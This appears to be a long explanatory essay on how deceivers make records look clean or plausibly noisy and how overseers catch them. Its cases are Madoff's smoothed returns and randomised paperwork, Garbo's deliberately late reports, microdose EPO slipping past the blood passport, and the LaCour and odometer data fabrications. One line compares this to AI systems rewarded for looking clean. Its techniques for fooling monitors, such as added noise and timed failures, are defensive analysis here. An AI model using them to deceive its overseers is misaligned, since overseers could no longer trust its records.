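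Funds that made up more of their investors' portfolios smoothed their returns slightly more. At a fund that made up about 3.7% of its investors' portfolios, reported returns followed the current quarter's market about 3% less closely, and the market of three quarters earlier about 7% more closely, than they would at a fund with a negligible share. Most of the smoothing therefore has little to do with how much a fund matters to its investors. Other evidence still suggests that investors want smooth returns. They committed less money to private property funds after periods when the funds' values followed the market more closely, and the funds' returns varied least while managers were raising money for a new fund.

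It is less clear that investors knowingly pay for smoothed returns. Estimates cited by Jackson and colleagues suggest that private property funds earn 3 to 4 percentage points a year less than public market indices. Yet US public pension funds put $4 into them for every $1 they put into listed property. The investor Cliff Asness, who calls such smoothing "volatility laundering", argues that the lack of a market price may be part of the attraction. The economist Timothy Riddiough argues that US public pension funds accept lower returns in exchange for a "veil of illiquidity". But other research attributes pension funds' appetite for private assets to excessive optimism about past returns, or to the influence of consultants and other pension funds. Investors with those motives could buy the same assets without wanting the smoothing.

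There is also evidence that investors sometimes see through inflated returns and punish the managers who report them. Some poorly performing managers of buyout and venture funds raised their valuations while seeking new money, but they were unlikely to raise another fund. Jackson and colleagues found no such penalty in private property funds. They argue that the people who choose the investments benefit from smooth returns at the expense of the people whose money they invest. An investment officer with a smooth portfolio may keep his job and avoid awkward questions from his board, while taxpayers and pensioners bear the cost of lower returns. In support, they found that pension boards with more political appointees committed a larger share of their assets to each fund. If they are right, the officer may already know what he is buying while the pensioners do not, and better disclosure to him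 would change little.

### Targets of zero incidents

An overseer can create the same pressure by setting a target of zero incidents. A building site can reach zero either by preventing accidents or by not reporting them. Preventing every minor injury would take time, money and some luck, while keeping them out of the log only requires workers to stay quiet. If the whole crew loses a bonus over one reported cut, a worker who cuts his hand will have colleagues who want him not to report it. A death or a broken leg is much harder to leave out. Minor injuries may therefore disappear from the log while the serious risks remain.

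Comparisons of contractors with and without such targets do not show how often this happens. Neucom's *Zero harm safety management and safety differently*, a critical account of one such study, reports that contractors with a zero-accident programme had four deaths and 214 major injuries on large construction sites, while the others had no deaths and 135 major injuries. That is 7 and 6 deaths or major injuries per £1 billion of turnover, respectively. If both groups had the same risk of death relative to turnover, all four deaths would still fall in the first group about one time in nine. The figures also do not measure how many injuries people failed to report.

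Two other studies found more deaths where there were fewer minor incidents. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, Flight Safety Foundation, 2000) compared each major US airline's rate of non-fatal events with the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die, using data from January 1990 to March 1996. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so airlines with more non-fatal events tended to have a slightly lower risk of death.

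Barnett and Wang do not claim that the airlines with few incidents were hiding them, and their figures fit that explanation badly. Under-reporting should affect minor incidents most, because they are the easiest to hide, but the negative correlation is strongest for serious accidents. Barnett had already pointed out in *World Aviation Safety Data* (1997) that removing minor events from the count made it a worse guide to the risk of death.

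Chance is a better explanation. The long-established national airlines had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996. Even if all these airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that one would do as badly as USAir, which had the worst record. And if the correlations came from ten airlines, chance alone would produce one at least as far from zero as −0.34 about a third of the time. The study therefore gives an overseer reason not to treat a low incident count as proof of safety, but no reason to prefer an airline with many incidents. The trend over time supports the same caution. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, the reported rate of incidents and accidents on US domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds. Fuller reporting might explain some of the increase.

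*Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found a statistically significant inverse relation between fatal and non-fatal accidents in Finnish construction from 1977 to 1991. If Saloniemi and Oksanen used one pair of figures a year, they had only 15 pairs, and a simple correlation would need a magnitude of at least 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level. The fatality rate also rose when the volume of building fell, so a slump in construction may have affected both kinds of accident. Saloniemi and Oksanen think the results support the idea that fatal and non-fatal accidents have different causes, but they add that the non-fatal figures also depend on how accident statistics are produced.

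Under-reporting may have played a smaller part in Finland than it would elsewhere. According to Construction Industry RT's *Janne Sysi-Aho explains why statistics lie and tell the truth* (2024), the country's insurance system records all occupational accidents, which is rare internationally. But someone still has to report an injury to the insurer, and the system may have worked less well in the 1970s. A later Finnish report, *Rakennusalan tyoturvallisuuden kehitys* (2023), found that construction safety had improved mainly for severe accidents, while the number of minor ones was about the same as ten years before. The numbers of minor and severe accidents can therefore change differently without anyone hiding anything.

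### How the demand changes the odds

Demand for smooth records keeps some concealers from adding enough noise, which makes a clean record stronger evidence of concealment. But it also weakens that evidence by making clean records more common among honest people, since it leads them to smooth their own records and drives away some who do not.

In the example of 2,000 subjects with crude concealers, a spotless record raised the probability of concealment to 24%, partly because only 10% of honest subjects had one. If the demand for smoothness raises that share to 40%, honest subjects produce 760 spotless records and concealers still produce 60, so the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5 and the probability of concealment to 7.3%. A blemished record also becomes weaker evidence of honesty, as the probability of concealment given one rises from 2.3% to 3.4%. Statistical flags become less informative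 for the same reason if the overseer sets them by comparison with funds that smooth their records lawfully. Something similar may happen with AI systems if developers reward behaviour that merely looks clean.

A clean record is therefore most informative when a blemish would hurt a concealer much more than an honest subject. A Ponzi scheme may collapse if one bad quarter frightens its clients, while an honest fund with the same loss can sell its holdings and pay everyone who wants to leave. But if the honest fund's manager would lose his job over that quarter, he has nearly as much reason to smooth the record.

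## Madoff's smooth returns and artificially untidy paperwork

Bernard Madoff's fund was a Ponzi scheme that collapsed in December 2008, losing about $17 billion of its investors' principal. Clients saw monthly returns that hardly ever fell. Auditors and regulators also saw statements and trading records, which his staff made to look random and even worn, according to witnesses at a later trial. The case is a useful test of whether deceivers avoid records that look too clean, because the same firm made its paperwork look untidy but left its returns smooth.

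### Three losing months in 87

Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist in Boston, studied Madoff because his firm's marketing department wanted a product with the same results. He concluded that nobody could honestly produce those results with the strategy Madoff described, and he sent the SEC a series of warnings starting in May 2000. His papers in the SEC's *Requested Files* (2001) show that Madoff reported losses in 3 of the 87 months from January 1993 to March 2000. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell in 26 of those months. In August 1998 it fell 14.58%, while Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%.

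Markopolos's firm had run a similar product, which lost money in months when the market fell, though less than the market did. The index fell in 26 of the 87 months, so about 30% is a reasonable estimate of how often an honest fund with this strategy would lose money. If the months are independent, the same binomial calculation as before puts the chance of 3 or fewer losing months at about one in 3 billion. If the three months of each quarter always rose or fell together, the chance would be about one in 2,200. With independent months and a loss rate of 20%, it would be one in 140,000. With a loss rate of 10%, it would be 2%, which would hardly justify an accusation.

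Other people have published different counts. Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001) examined Fairfield Sentry, a feeder fund that passed its clients' money to Madoff. In *The Rat Without a Tail* (2009), the actuary Susan Forray quotes Markopolos's 2005 count for the same fund and adds a later one of her own. Sherwood News found that 198 of the fund's 215 monthly returns up to 2008 were positive.

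| Count | Period | Losing months | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markopolos, early submission | 87 months to March 2000 | 3 | −1.44% |
| Institutional Investor | 139 months to February 2001 | 4 | −0.55% |
| Markopolos, 2005 | about 14½ years | 7 | "extremely small" |
| Forray | December 1990 to April 2007 | 14 | between 0 and −1% |
| Sherwood News | 215 months to October 2008 | at most 17 | −0.64% |

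Most of the differences between the counts come from the periods covered. The early submission also used figures from another investor with Madoff, the Broyhill All-Weather Fund, which probably explains why it contains a larger loss than Fairfield Sentry ever reported. Markopolos's seven and Forray's 14 are harder to reconcile, because their periods end only about two years apart. Either half of the 14 losing months fell in those two years, one of the counts is wrong, or months near zero were counted differently. The disagreement hardly matters for the test, because at a 30% loss rate even 17 losing months in 215 would occur in fewer than one honest record in 100 trillion.

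### What the claimed strategy could produce

Madoff called his strategy a split-strike conversion. He said he bought 30 to 35 stocks that together tracked the S&P 100, an index of large companies, along with put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level. He said he also sold call options, which bring in money immediately but give up any gain above a higher set level. The options limit large gains and losses, but the fund still moves with the market between the two levels, so it should lose money in many months when the index slips by one or two per cent.

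In *Mr. Madoff's Amazing Returns*, Bernard and Boyle (2009) simulated the strategy from December 1990 to October 2008, with the option strike prices set 5% below and 5% above the index. The simulated fund earned 11.68% a year with a volatility of 10.72%. Fairfield Sentry reported a similar return of 10.59%, but its volatility was only 2.45%. Its Sharpe ratio was 2.47, compared with 0.66 for the simulation. Even the simulation overstated returns, because it priced puts and calls using the same volatility. Index puts usually cost more than that, and correcting for this lowered the simulated return by about 5 percentage points a year.

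Bernard and Boyle also derived limits for the strategy from standard option pricing theory, and concluded that Madoff's claims were "theoretically impossible". Their conclusion is true of a manager who only holds the index, but Madoff also claimed to be good at choosing shares and timing the market. Clauss, Roncalli and Weisang, whom they cite, could imitate his returns only by assuming that his choice of shares added 8.5% a year. Bernard and Boyle answer that someone that skilled would not have needed to buy so much protection.

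Forray looked at a real fund that used a split-strike strategy from 1982 to 2009. When its index moved by 1%, the fund typically moved by about 0.42% in the same direction, while Fairfield Sentry moved by less than 0.06%. She also estimated that options limiting monthly losses to about half a per cent would have reduced the average return to roughly 0.35% a month, yet Fairfield Sentry reported 0.90%. Madoff seemed to have protection against losses without having paid for it, and this imbalance explains the high bias ratios of his feeder funds.

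Madoff's returns would have looked less strange if he had not claimed a particular strategy. Institutional Investor compared Fairfield Sentry with 41 funds that had equally long records, and two of them were less volatile. Both were market-neutral funds, which try to avoid moving with the market. An overseer who screened only for low volatility would have ranked both as more suspicious than Madoff's. Markopolos could be much more confident because the strategy Madoff named implied a loss rate.

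### Whether the losses were there for show

Neither the trial testimony reported by Carrier Management, a trade journal that carried Bloomberg's coverage, nor Reuters' *Fake trades, a fridge used in Madoff fraud* (2013) shows that Madoff reported a few losses to make the gains believable, though he may have. The only relevant story describes the opposite. Frank DiPascali, Madoff's former finance chief, testified that a colleague had inserted fake trades into statements so that clients would seem to have escaped the stock market crash of 1987.

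All three losses in Markopolos's early count fell in months when the S&P 500 also fell. Three losses placed at random in the 87 months would do this only about 2.5% of the time, so whoever produced the figures probably looked at the market first. But the record shows no losses in the 64 months after November 1994, though the index fell in 17 of them. This is some indirect evidence that the losses were not a disguise, because someone using them that way would probably not have stopped for more than five years.

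Losing months seem to have become more common later. Institutional Investor found four up to February 2001, and Forray found 14 up to April 2007, so at least ten fell in the last 74 months, a rate of about 14%, compared with 3% before. In May 2001, early in this second period, Institutional Investor and Barron's both questioned the consistency of Madoff's returns. He may have responded by allowing more losses. But the stock market had also started falling, and he was already telling Institutional Investor that the strategy had become harder to manage. Invented returns that followed the market even slightly would have shown more losses anyway.

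If the reported losses were meant to disguise the fraud, they worked poorly. In a letter kept by the SEC (2006), a "concerned citizen" complained about Madoff and a firm that sold his returns: "No down months and low volatility all the time just doesn't add up." Fairfield Sentry had reported at least seven down months by then, but they were too small for this person to notice or remember. The mathematician and investor Edward Thorp, who examined Madoff for a client, heard of people who had been "winning every month for more than ten years".

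Madoff had an easier answer to questions about his smooth returns. He told Institutional Investor that the low volatility was an illusion created by looking only at monthly and annual figures, and that within a day, a week or a month it was "all over the place". Investors who believed him had an explanation to go with the smooth record.

### Documents made to look ordinary

Madoff and his staff took much more care with the paperwork. In 1992, the SEC began to investigate Avellino & Bienes, a Florida firm that sent its clients' money to Madoff. DiPascali testified that the firm's statements did not match the strategy it had described to its customers. Madoff told his staff to redo at least three years of the statements. According to DiPascali, Annette Bongiorno, who ran the advisory business, created new share purchases and randomised the trade numbers. She asked for a money transfer to be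 turned into a General Motors dividend, which would attract less suspicion, and the staff picked popular companies such as Ford and Intel for the fake trades.

Later the firm automated the work. Richard Dietrich, a senior IBM technician and expert witness for the prosecution, examined code by two of Madoff's programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez. According to Finextra's *Madoff programmers generated thousands of random trade documents to dupe auditors*, he testified that the programs generated false transaction numbers, dates and time stamps, and assigned international banks at random as the other parties to the trades. One program produced random times within London trading hours. Others faked statements from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), the central body that records which firms hold which American securities.

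These preparations nearly failed when an auditor from the accounting firm KPMG asked for records from a day that DiPascali had not prepared. DiPascali said that, with the auditor standing over him, he phoned O'Hara and asked him to fetch the documents from the archives, ignoring his protests. Later he found O'Hara, Perez and a colleague, Joann Crupi, tossing the new report around "like a medicine ball" so that it would look used. They also put it in a refrigerator because it was still hot from the printer.

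DiPascali had good reason to please the prosecutors, because he had pleaded guilty, faced up to 125 years in prison and hoped for a much shorter sentence. Defence lawyers called him a liar in search of a deal, and all five defendants said that Madoff had deceived them too. In March 2014 the jury convicted O'Hara, Perez, Bongiorno, Crupi and Daniel Bonventre, the director of operations. The verdict does not mean that the jurors believed every detail, and the story of the refrigerator depends mainly on DiPascali. The evidence for randomisation is stronger, because prosecutors showed the jury handwritten notes that DiPascali attributed to Bongiorno, and Dietrich described software that others could examine.

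### Why Madoff roughened only the papers

Madoff and his staff plainly understood that a fake record could look suspicious, at least in paperwork. The most likely reason they did so little to make the returns less smooth is that clients would have objected to the added volatility. With the same return and the simulated strategy's 10.72% volatility, Fairfield Sentry's Sharpe ratio would have fallen from 2.47 to about 0.56. Random trade numbers didn't make the fund less attractive, because clients didn't consider them when choosing it.

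Markopolos heard from several sources about a London firm that asked to send in accountants from a large independent practice. Madoff's side replied that, for secrecy, only his brother could audit the business. The firm invested more than $200 million anyway because the low volatility was attractive. Markopolos himself warned that the story is hearsay. If it is true, the smooth returns led a client to overlook a refusal that should have ended the discussion.

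Forray mentions the suggestion that some investors also suspected Madoff of front-running, in which a broker trades for itself or favoured clients before carrying out other customers' orders. This is illegal, but it would have made Fairfield Sentry's investors richer, so the suspicion may not have worried them. The smooth returns showed that something was wrong with Madoff's account of them, but not what he was doing.

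In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's inspector general told the US Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008, several of which mentioned his consistent returns. He also found that the SEC's examinations in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, and that examiners accepted Madoff's implausible answers.

Familiarity with Madoff's business seems to have made some SEC staff more trusting. In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc*, a November 2005 email exchange about Markopolos's latest submission, Peter Lamore (2005) admitted that the talk of a Ponzi scheme had at first left him "a bit spooked", but said he felt much better after reading the analysis. He thought Markopolos was after a reward. The SEC had got much of its detailed understanding of Madoff's operations from Madoff himself, yet Lamore thought that understanding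 refuted most of the allegations.

### What the added noise could not hide

A random number on a trade ticket is hard to check, but anyone can compare a share price with the market's. Bruce Dubinsky, a forensic accountant who testified for the government, said most of the trades on customers' statements either exceeded the whole market's volume for the day or had prices outside the day's range, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jury Told of Smoke And Mirrors with Accounting Statements*. He also found trades that "magically" moved between versions of the same statement. Repairing a false statement made it contradict any earlier copy that survived.

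The options trades Madoff claimed to make were also too large for the market. Markopolos calculated that on 2 May 2000 all the outstanding S&P 100 call options on the Chicago exchange covered $7.9 billion of shares, and all the puts covered $9.5 billion. He estimated that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion or more, and all of it supposedly needed both kinds of option. Madoff claimed to buy nearly all his options privately from other firms. In emails that the SEC discovered in 2004, employees of one of his investors concluded that he could not have found anyone to sell them to him.

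Madoff's answers also conflicted with one another. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) reports that he told examiners he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He said he had stopped using options after January 2004, although the complaint the examiners were investigating described options as part of his strategy. The examiners had a list of his clients but contacted none of them.

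The most direct test was to ask somebody else whether the trades had happened. In 1992 SEC staff sought DTC's records but got them from Madoff. Kotz thinks they would have had "an excellent chance" of uncovering the fraud that year if they had gone to DTC itself. In 2003 examiners drafted a letter requesting trading data from the National Association of Securities Dealers, which regulated brokers, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In 2005 Barclays, which Madoff had named as clearing trades for his brokers in London, reported no recent transactions in his account. It mentioned that a British affiliate also did business with a Madoff company, but nobody at the SEC contacted the affiliate.

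DTC's records would have shown some shares, because Madoff also ran a genuine brokerage that traded heavily, so the useful check was to compare the number of shares DTC held for him with the number on his clients' statements. Benefits Canada reports that Kotz concluded a check with the clearing agency would have shown immediately that Madoff was trading nowhere near the volume he claimed. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reproduces his finding that a simple inquiry to one of several outside parties could have revealed this.

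A senior examiner told Kotz that people who run Ponzi schemes are "not going to hesitate to lie to create records", according to Insurance Journal (2009). Madoff's programmers had already automated false DTC statements, but they could not alter what DTC would tell the SEC. In May 2006 Madoff testified to the SEC that he cleared his trades through DTC, and gave his account number. He later said he had thought it was "game over" and was "astonished" when the SEC did not follow up.

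## Deliberate errors and added noise in other records

Madoff's staff could make the paperwork untidy, but his clients were paying for smooth returns. Concealers whose audience expects some failures have good reason to fail deliberately or add noise. An intelligence service knows that its spies miss things, and a survey researcher knows that people rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so a flawless record would worry both.

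### Garbo's late letters

Juan Pujol García was a Spaniard who fed false reports to German intelligence during the Second World War. According to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*, he began on his own before the British recruited him. He arrived in Britain in April 1942 to work for MI5, the British security service, which gave him the code name Garbo. He and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of sub-agents who supposedly reported from Britain, Canada and North Africa. By 1944 the network had 27 sub-agents, each with a convincing life story, according to the publisher Thames & Hudson.

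MI5 wanted the Germans to trust Garbo so it could later use him to mislead them about Allied military plans. To earn that trust he had to send some true reports, but a timely warning of a real attack could have led to many deaths. One solution was to send an accurate warning too late. MI5's *Agent GARBO* gives the example of Operation Torch, the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942. A sub-agent on the River Clyde in Scotland reported that a convoy of troopships and warships had left port in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive after the warning was no longer useful.

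This failure made Garbo look well informed but unlucky. His information was correct, and the postmark suggested that he had sent it promptly and the airmail had delayed it. A postmark normally confirms independently when someone posted a letter, but the British controlled both Garbo and his letter's passage through the mail.

Garbo explained other failures differently. Histories of the case describe an imaginary sub-agent in Liverpool who should have noticed ships gathering there. Garbo told the Germans that the man had fallen ill. The sub-agent later "died", and MI5 put a death notice in a local newspaper to support the story. Losing an invented agent mattered little, and his silence did little damage to Garbo's own reputation.

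An agent who was always right would have been hard to believe. Someone watching a port misses some convoys and misjudges where others are going. If a genuine spy gave a correct and timely warning of 30% of major operations, he would do so six times in a row only about once in 1,400 attempts. An officer who received six such warnings in a row might reasonably wonder whether the other side was supplying them to build trust.

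MI5 would never have given away six real operations, so its greater worry was silence. The same genuine spy would miss all six about 12% of the time. The Germans would probably have stopped relying on a spy who did, even though it would not prove he was a fraud. The late letters avoided both problems because they made Garbo seem to have good sources without giving the Germans anything they could use in time.

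In *Garbo*, Fry (2023) quotes the historian Michael Smith, who calls Garbo the agent most trusted by the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. It is hard to say how much his deliberate failures contributed to that trust, because he also sent an enormous amount of material. MI5 cites the official history's assessment that the Germans, at least in Spain, had so much information from his network that they made no further attempt to infiltrate Britain. By relying on Garbo, they lost a chance to check him against an agent of their own.

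A suspicious officer could still have looked at which reports came late. Suppose Garbo had sent 20 reports and only the 5 most important had arrived too late to use. If lateness had nothing to do with importance, the chance of those 5 being the late ones would be one in 15,504. The officer would also have had to consider innocent reasons, since a country preparing an attack may well delay its mail. But a deliberate failure, unlike an ordinary mistake, has to happen where the truth would do harm.

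### A blood profile within normal limits

Some endurance athletes take erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce more red blood cells. The Athlete Biological Passport, an anti-doping programme, looks for the effects of doping on an athlete's blood over time. According to *Comparison between standard hematological parameters and blood doping biomarkers*, the programme tracks the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, and the percentage of reticulocytes, or young red cells. An algorithm sets limits for each athlete that should contain 99% of results if the athlete is not doping, and experts review the profiles.

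The limits start from the whole population and become more personal with each test. Let $m$ be the current estimate of an athlete's average haemoglobin, $A$ the variance of that estimate, and $W$ the variance of one athlete's results around his own average. A new result $y$ changes the estimate and its variance to

$$A' = \frac{1}{1/A + 1/W}, \qquad m' = A'\left(\frac{m}{A} + \frac{y}{W}\right),$$

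and the next result should fall between $m' - 2.58\sqrt{A'+W}$ and $m' + 2.58\sqrt{A'+W}$.

*Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO* (Ashenden, Gough and colleagues, 2011) gives a worked example in which the population average is 148 grams per litre, $A$ starts at 57.15 and $W$ is 28.22. A new athlete's first result should therefore fall between 124 and 172. If it is 134, the estimate of his average drops to 138.6 and the limits for his second test become 121 and 156. A second result of 160 would then be abnormal for him, even though it is within the limits for a new athlete.

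The limits cannot shrink to a single number, however many tests the athlete takes. His results without doping still have a variance of 28.22, so even perfect knowledge of his average would leave a range of about 14 on either side. An athlete who dopes can also keep his results within that range. The algorithm uses every result to update the limits, so doped results can shift them.

Athletes seem to have adapted to blood tests before. Ashenden and colleagues recount that after the International Ski Federation expanded its testing, skiers' average haemoglobin fell from 162 grams per litre in 1997–1999 to 148. It later gradually rose again while reticulocyte levels fell, and the researchers who analysed the figures thought skiers had probably found new ways to manipulate their blood. This evidence is circumstantial, since nobody observed the skiers doping.

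Ashenden and colleagues gave small doses of EPO to ten healthy men who trained regularly in endurance sports, to test whether the doping could escape detection by the passport. The men's total haemoglobin rose by about 10%, roughly as much as reinfusing two bags of blood would have added, though with so few people the rise was not statistically significant. The passport software flagged none of the men during the treatment, at a threshold that only one in 1,000 results from undoped athletes should cross.

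It did flag one man before he had received any EPO. The passport combines haemoglobin and reticulocytes in the OFF-score,

$$\text{OFF-score} = \text{haemoglobin} - 60\sqrt{\text{reticulocyte percentage}},$$

which rises when someone has plenty of haemoglobin but is making few new cells, as happens after an athlete stops taking EPO. This man had 169 grams of haemoglobin per litre and only 0.26% reticulocytes, which gives a score of about 138. The experiment therefore produced one false alarm and no true ones.

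Two of the men came close to the 99.9th percentile threshold during treatment, but the doses were small enough to keep them below it. The software placed their sequences of results at the 99.88th and 99.87th percentiles. A cut-off at the 99th percentile would have caught both, but it would also flag about ten honest athletes in every 1,000 instead of one.

Ten people are too few to show that the passport always fails. If it caught a quarter of athletes who doped this way, it would still miss all ten volunteers about 6% of the time. *Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a 2022 review, also points out that the experiment collected no samples after the treatment ended, when the body's reaction might have been easier to see. Nor does the experiment show how many athletes dope this way. The review reports that athletes have switched to small doses in response to testing, and that some have used them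 to disguise the changes that a blood transfusion leaves in their profile. Disguising a transfusion this way resembles adding noise, because the athlete makes one change to the record to hide another.

The passport is more sensitive to larger disturbances. It detected 63% of people who had given 450 millilitres of blood, according to *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection of Autologous Blood* (2025). To detect smaller ones, researchers have turned to RNA, the molecule that carries instructions from genes, and particularly to RNA from genes involved in making red cells. Loria, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *The use of RNA‐based 5'‐aminolevulinate synthase 2 biomarkers in dried blood spots*, found that RNA from a gene called *ALAS2* improved the detection of small EPO doses and could distinguish them from the effects of low oxygen. Because many honest athletes train at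 altitude, it also matters that *ALAS2* and a second gene, *CA1*, seem less sensitive to altitude and iron injections than the reticulocyte percentage is, according to *Comparison of Dried Blood Spot Sampling Methods for RNA‐Based Biomarker Measurement* (2026).

The new markers help because an athlete who has kept his haemoglobin and reticulocytes within limits may not have done the same for other markers. But athletes who dope will have a reason to beat a new marker as soon as the passport includes it, while volunteers in an experiment have none, so detection rates from such experiments are probably higher than the passport would achieve in the long run.

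### A survey with the wrong kind of noise

In 2014 the journal *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour, a graduate student in Los Angeles, and the political scientist Donald Green. It reported that a roughly 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel warmer towards gay people, and that the effect lasted more than a year. The data supposedly came from 11,948 voters in Los Angeles County who answered the same questions in several waves. One question was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings from 0 to 100.

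David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and planned to extend it. They were surprised that people's answers were far more consistent from wave to wave than in any other survey they had seen, and that an unusually high share of people had agreed to take part. They put their doubts aside until May 2015, when their own pilot study got a much lower response rate. They called the survey firm they believed had done the original work, and it told them it had never heard of the project.

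In *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) then compared the first wave of LaCour's survey with an older national survey that he had access to, the 2012 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP). They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of people in one survey and 50% in another give answers of 45 or below, for example, the gap at 45 is 10 percentage points. The largest gap between LaCour's first wave and CCAP was 0.9 points, which could easily be chance. When they tried samples from Philadelphia, Miami and another national survey, the gaps ranged from 17 to 28 points. Even the Californians within CCAP differed from LaCour's supposed Californians by 6 points.

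The first wave therefore looked realistic, probably because its answers came from real people surveyed by someone else. The later waves were less convincing. Some of the clearest signs of this come from the second study's control group, which canvassers were not supposed to visit.

| Wave | People who answered | Exactly 50 | Exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,203 | 231 (19%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 1,039 | 34 (3%) | 38 (4%) |
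| 3 | 1,055 | 23 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| 4 | 1,066 | 20 (2%) | 45 (4%) |

People with no strong opinion tend to choose 50, and we would expect them to choose it again. Here almost all of them moved a few points away from it. Added noise would also explain the zeros. If someone adds random noise to a score of 3, the result will sometimes fall below 0, where the scale ends, and rounding those scores up to 0 creates a new cluster. The changes also fit a bell curve too closely. None of the 3,160 later answers fell far from it, although in a real survey at least one person would probably have misread the scale or changed their mind dramatically.

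The correlations between waves are more revealing still, and a simple model shows why. Suppose that each honest answer equals a stable attitude $T$ plus an error, so that the first three answers are $T+e_1$, $T+e_2$ and $T+e_3$. The changes since the first wave are then $e_2-e_1$ and $e_3-e_1$. Both contain $e_1$, because someone who happened to answer too high the first time will seem to drop in both later waves. If the errors are independent and have the same variance $v$, the correlation between the two changes is

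$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(e_1)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(e_2-e_1)\,\operatorname{Var}(e_3-e_1)}} = \frac{v}{2v} = 0.5.$$

Lasting changes of mind would raise the correlation further. But if somebody makes each later wave by adding fresh noise to the first, the changes consist only of that noise, and their correlation is about 0. Broockman and colleagues found correlations of −0.01, 0.00 and 0.08.

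"Irregularities in LaCour (2014)" considers whether a new question format after the first wave could have caused the odd pattern at 50. The new format could have changed how people rounded, but it should also have given the later waves something in common that the first wave lacked. The data showed no such link, since a person's second answer added nothing to the first in predicting the third. The paper also reproduces one of the published results from the file to confirm that it was the right one. Finally, it reports that adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 to the CCAP answers, then rounding the results and cutting them off at 0 and 100, produced data that a statistical test could not distinguish from LaCour's third wave.

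Broockman and colleagues say that none of these irregularities is conclusive alone. Together with the survey firm's denial and a simple recipe that reproduces most of them, they make it very unlikely that the data are genuine. Green asked *Science* to retract the paper. LaCour published a rebuttal on 29 May, but Discover reported that he had admitted lying about parts of the data collection. Bartlett (2015), in *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour*, reports that he also admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist.

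If the noise was meant to make the later waves believable, it worked on Green and the journal. Leaving it out would also have been hard, since thousands of people giving identical answers in every wave would have looked absurd. But the record was still too clean with the noise in it, and Broockman and Kalla first became curious because the answers were so consistent.

### Mileages that nobody rounded

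More noise can be just as conspicuous. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three co-authors reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration at the top of a form instead of the bottom. One of their studies used odometer readings from 13,488 customers of an American car insurer. In 2021 the blog Data Colada, working with anonymous researchers, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the data.

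The file contained an old and a new odometer reading for each car, and the difference gave the miles driven. Most people drive a moderate amount and a few drive a great deal, but in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, the file listed 1,339 customers who had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles and none who had driven further. Round numbers were also no more common than other numbers among the new readings, though customers had supposedly written them by hand. The old readings contained many multiples of 100 and 1,000. A random number generator that picks whole numbers up to 50,000 would produce both patterns.

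Somebody also seems to have doubled the number of customers by copying them. Half of the old readings for the first car were in one font and half in another. Each of the 22 customers with four cars in the first font had a near-copy in the second, with all four old readings higher by less than 1,000 miles. Adding a small random number to each copied reading would have hidden the copies from a search for exact duplicates. But the matching pairs were still easy to recognise, and the added numbers removed the round numbers from the copies.

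The fabrication went undetected for years, partly because there seemed to be an innocent explanation. Researchers who repeated other experiments from the paper in 2020 noticed that the two groups of customers differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began. They suspected a mistake in assigning people to groups, which could explain the gap but not why thousands of people had stopped rounding their mileage. Data Colada stresses that it is impossible to tell from the data who fabricated them.

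### What invented noise has to match

Random noise is easy to generate, but the method often leaves a recognisable shape. Bell-curve noise lacks the occasional extreme answer, and uniform noise stops abruptly at its limit. The noise must also preserve people's rounding habits, the correlations between entries, and the differences between subgroups. LaCour's data also lacked an expected subgroup difference. Canvassers usually find that the people they reach differ from those they miss, but in his data the two groups started with the same attitudes.

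The number of requirements grows quickly with the size of the record. A dataset with 10 variables has 45 pairwise correlations, and if it covers four subgroups, a fabricator has 180 to get right. A fabricator who passes each of 20 independent checks 90% of the time would pass all of them only 12% of the time. An honest dataset that passes each check 99% of the time would pass all of them 82% of the time. At least one failure is therefore about 4.8 times as likely in the fabricated dataset. This is useful evidence, but 18% of such honest datasets would also fail at least one check.

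Someone faking a short record has fewer ways to make a mistake. A fund's 60 monthly returns have no subgroups and no rounding habits worth testing, so an investigator can mainly compare them with the market. Madoff's random time stamps were even easier to fake, because an auditor had little to compare them with. Statistical checks for invented noise work best when a record covers many people or objects, with several related measurements for each.

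The checks also depend on having the right data. *Can I trust this paper?* (2025) notes that people who alter data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove outliers and reduce variation, but these changes are much harder to see in a table of averages than in the underlying rows. Crone and Green (2025), in *Tools of the data detective*, reviewed the statistical tools available to psychologists and considered them rigorous, but found that many require strict conditions and are impractical to use. An overseer should therefore check that a tool suits the record before drawing conclusions from the result. Genuine answers from an on-screen slider, for example, may contain few round numbers.

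### Clinical data made by language models

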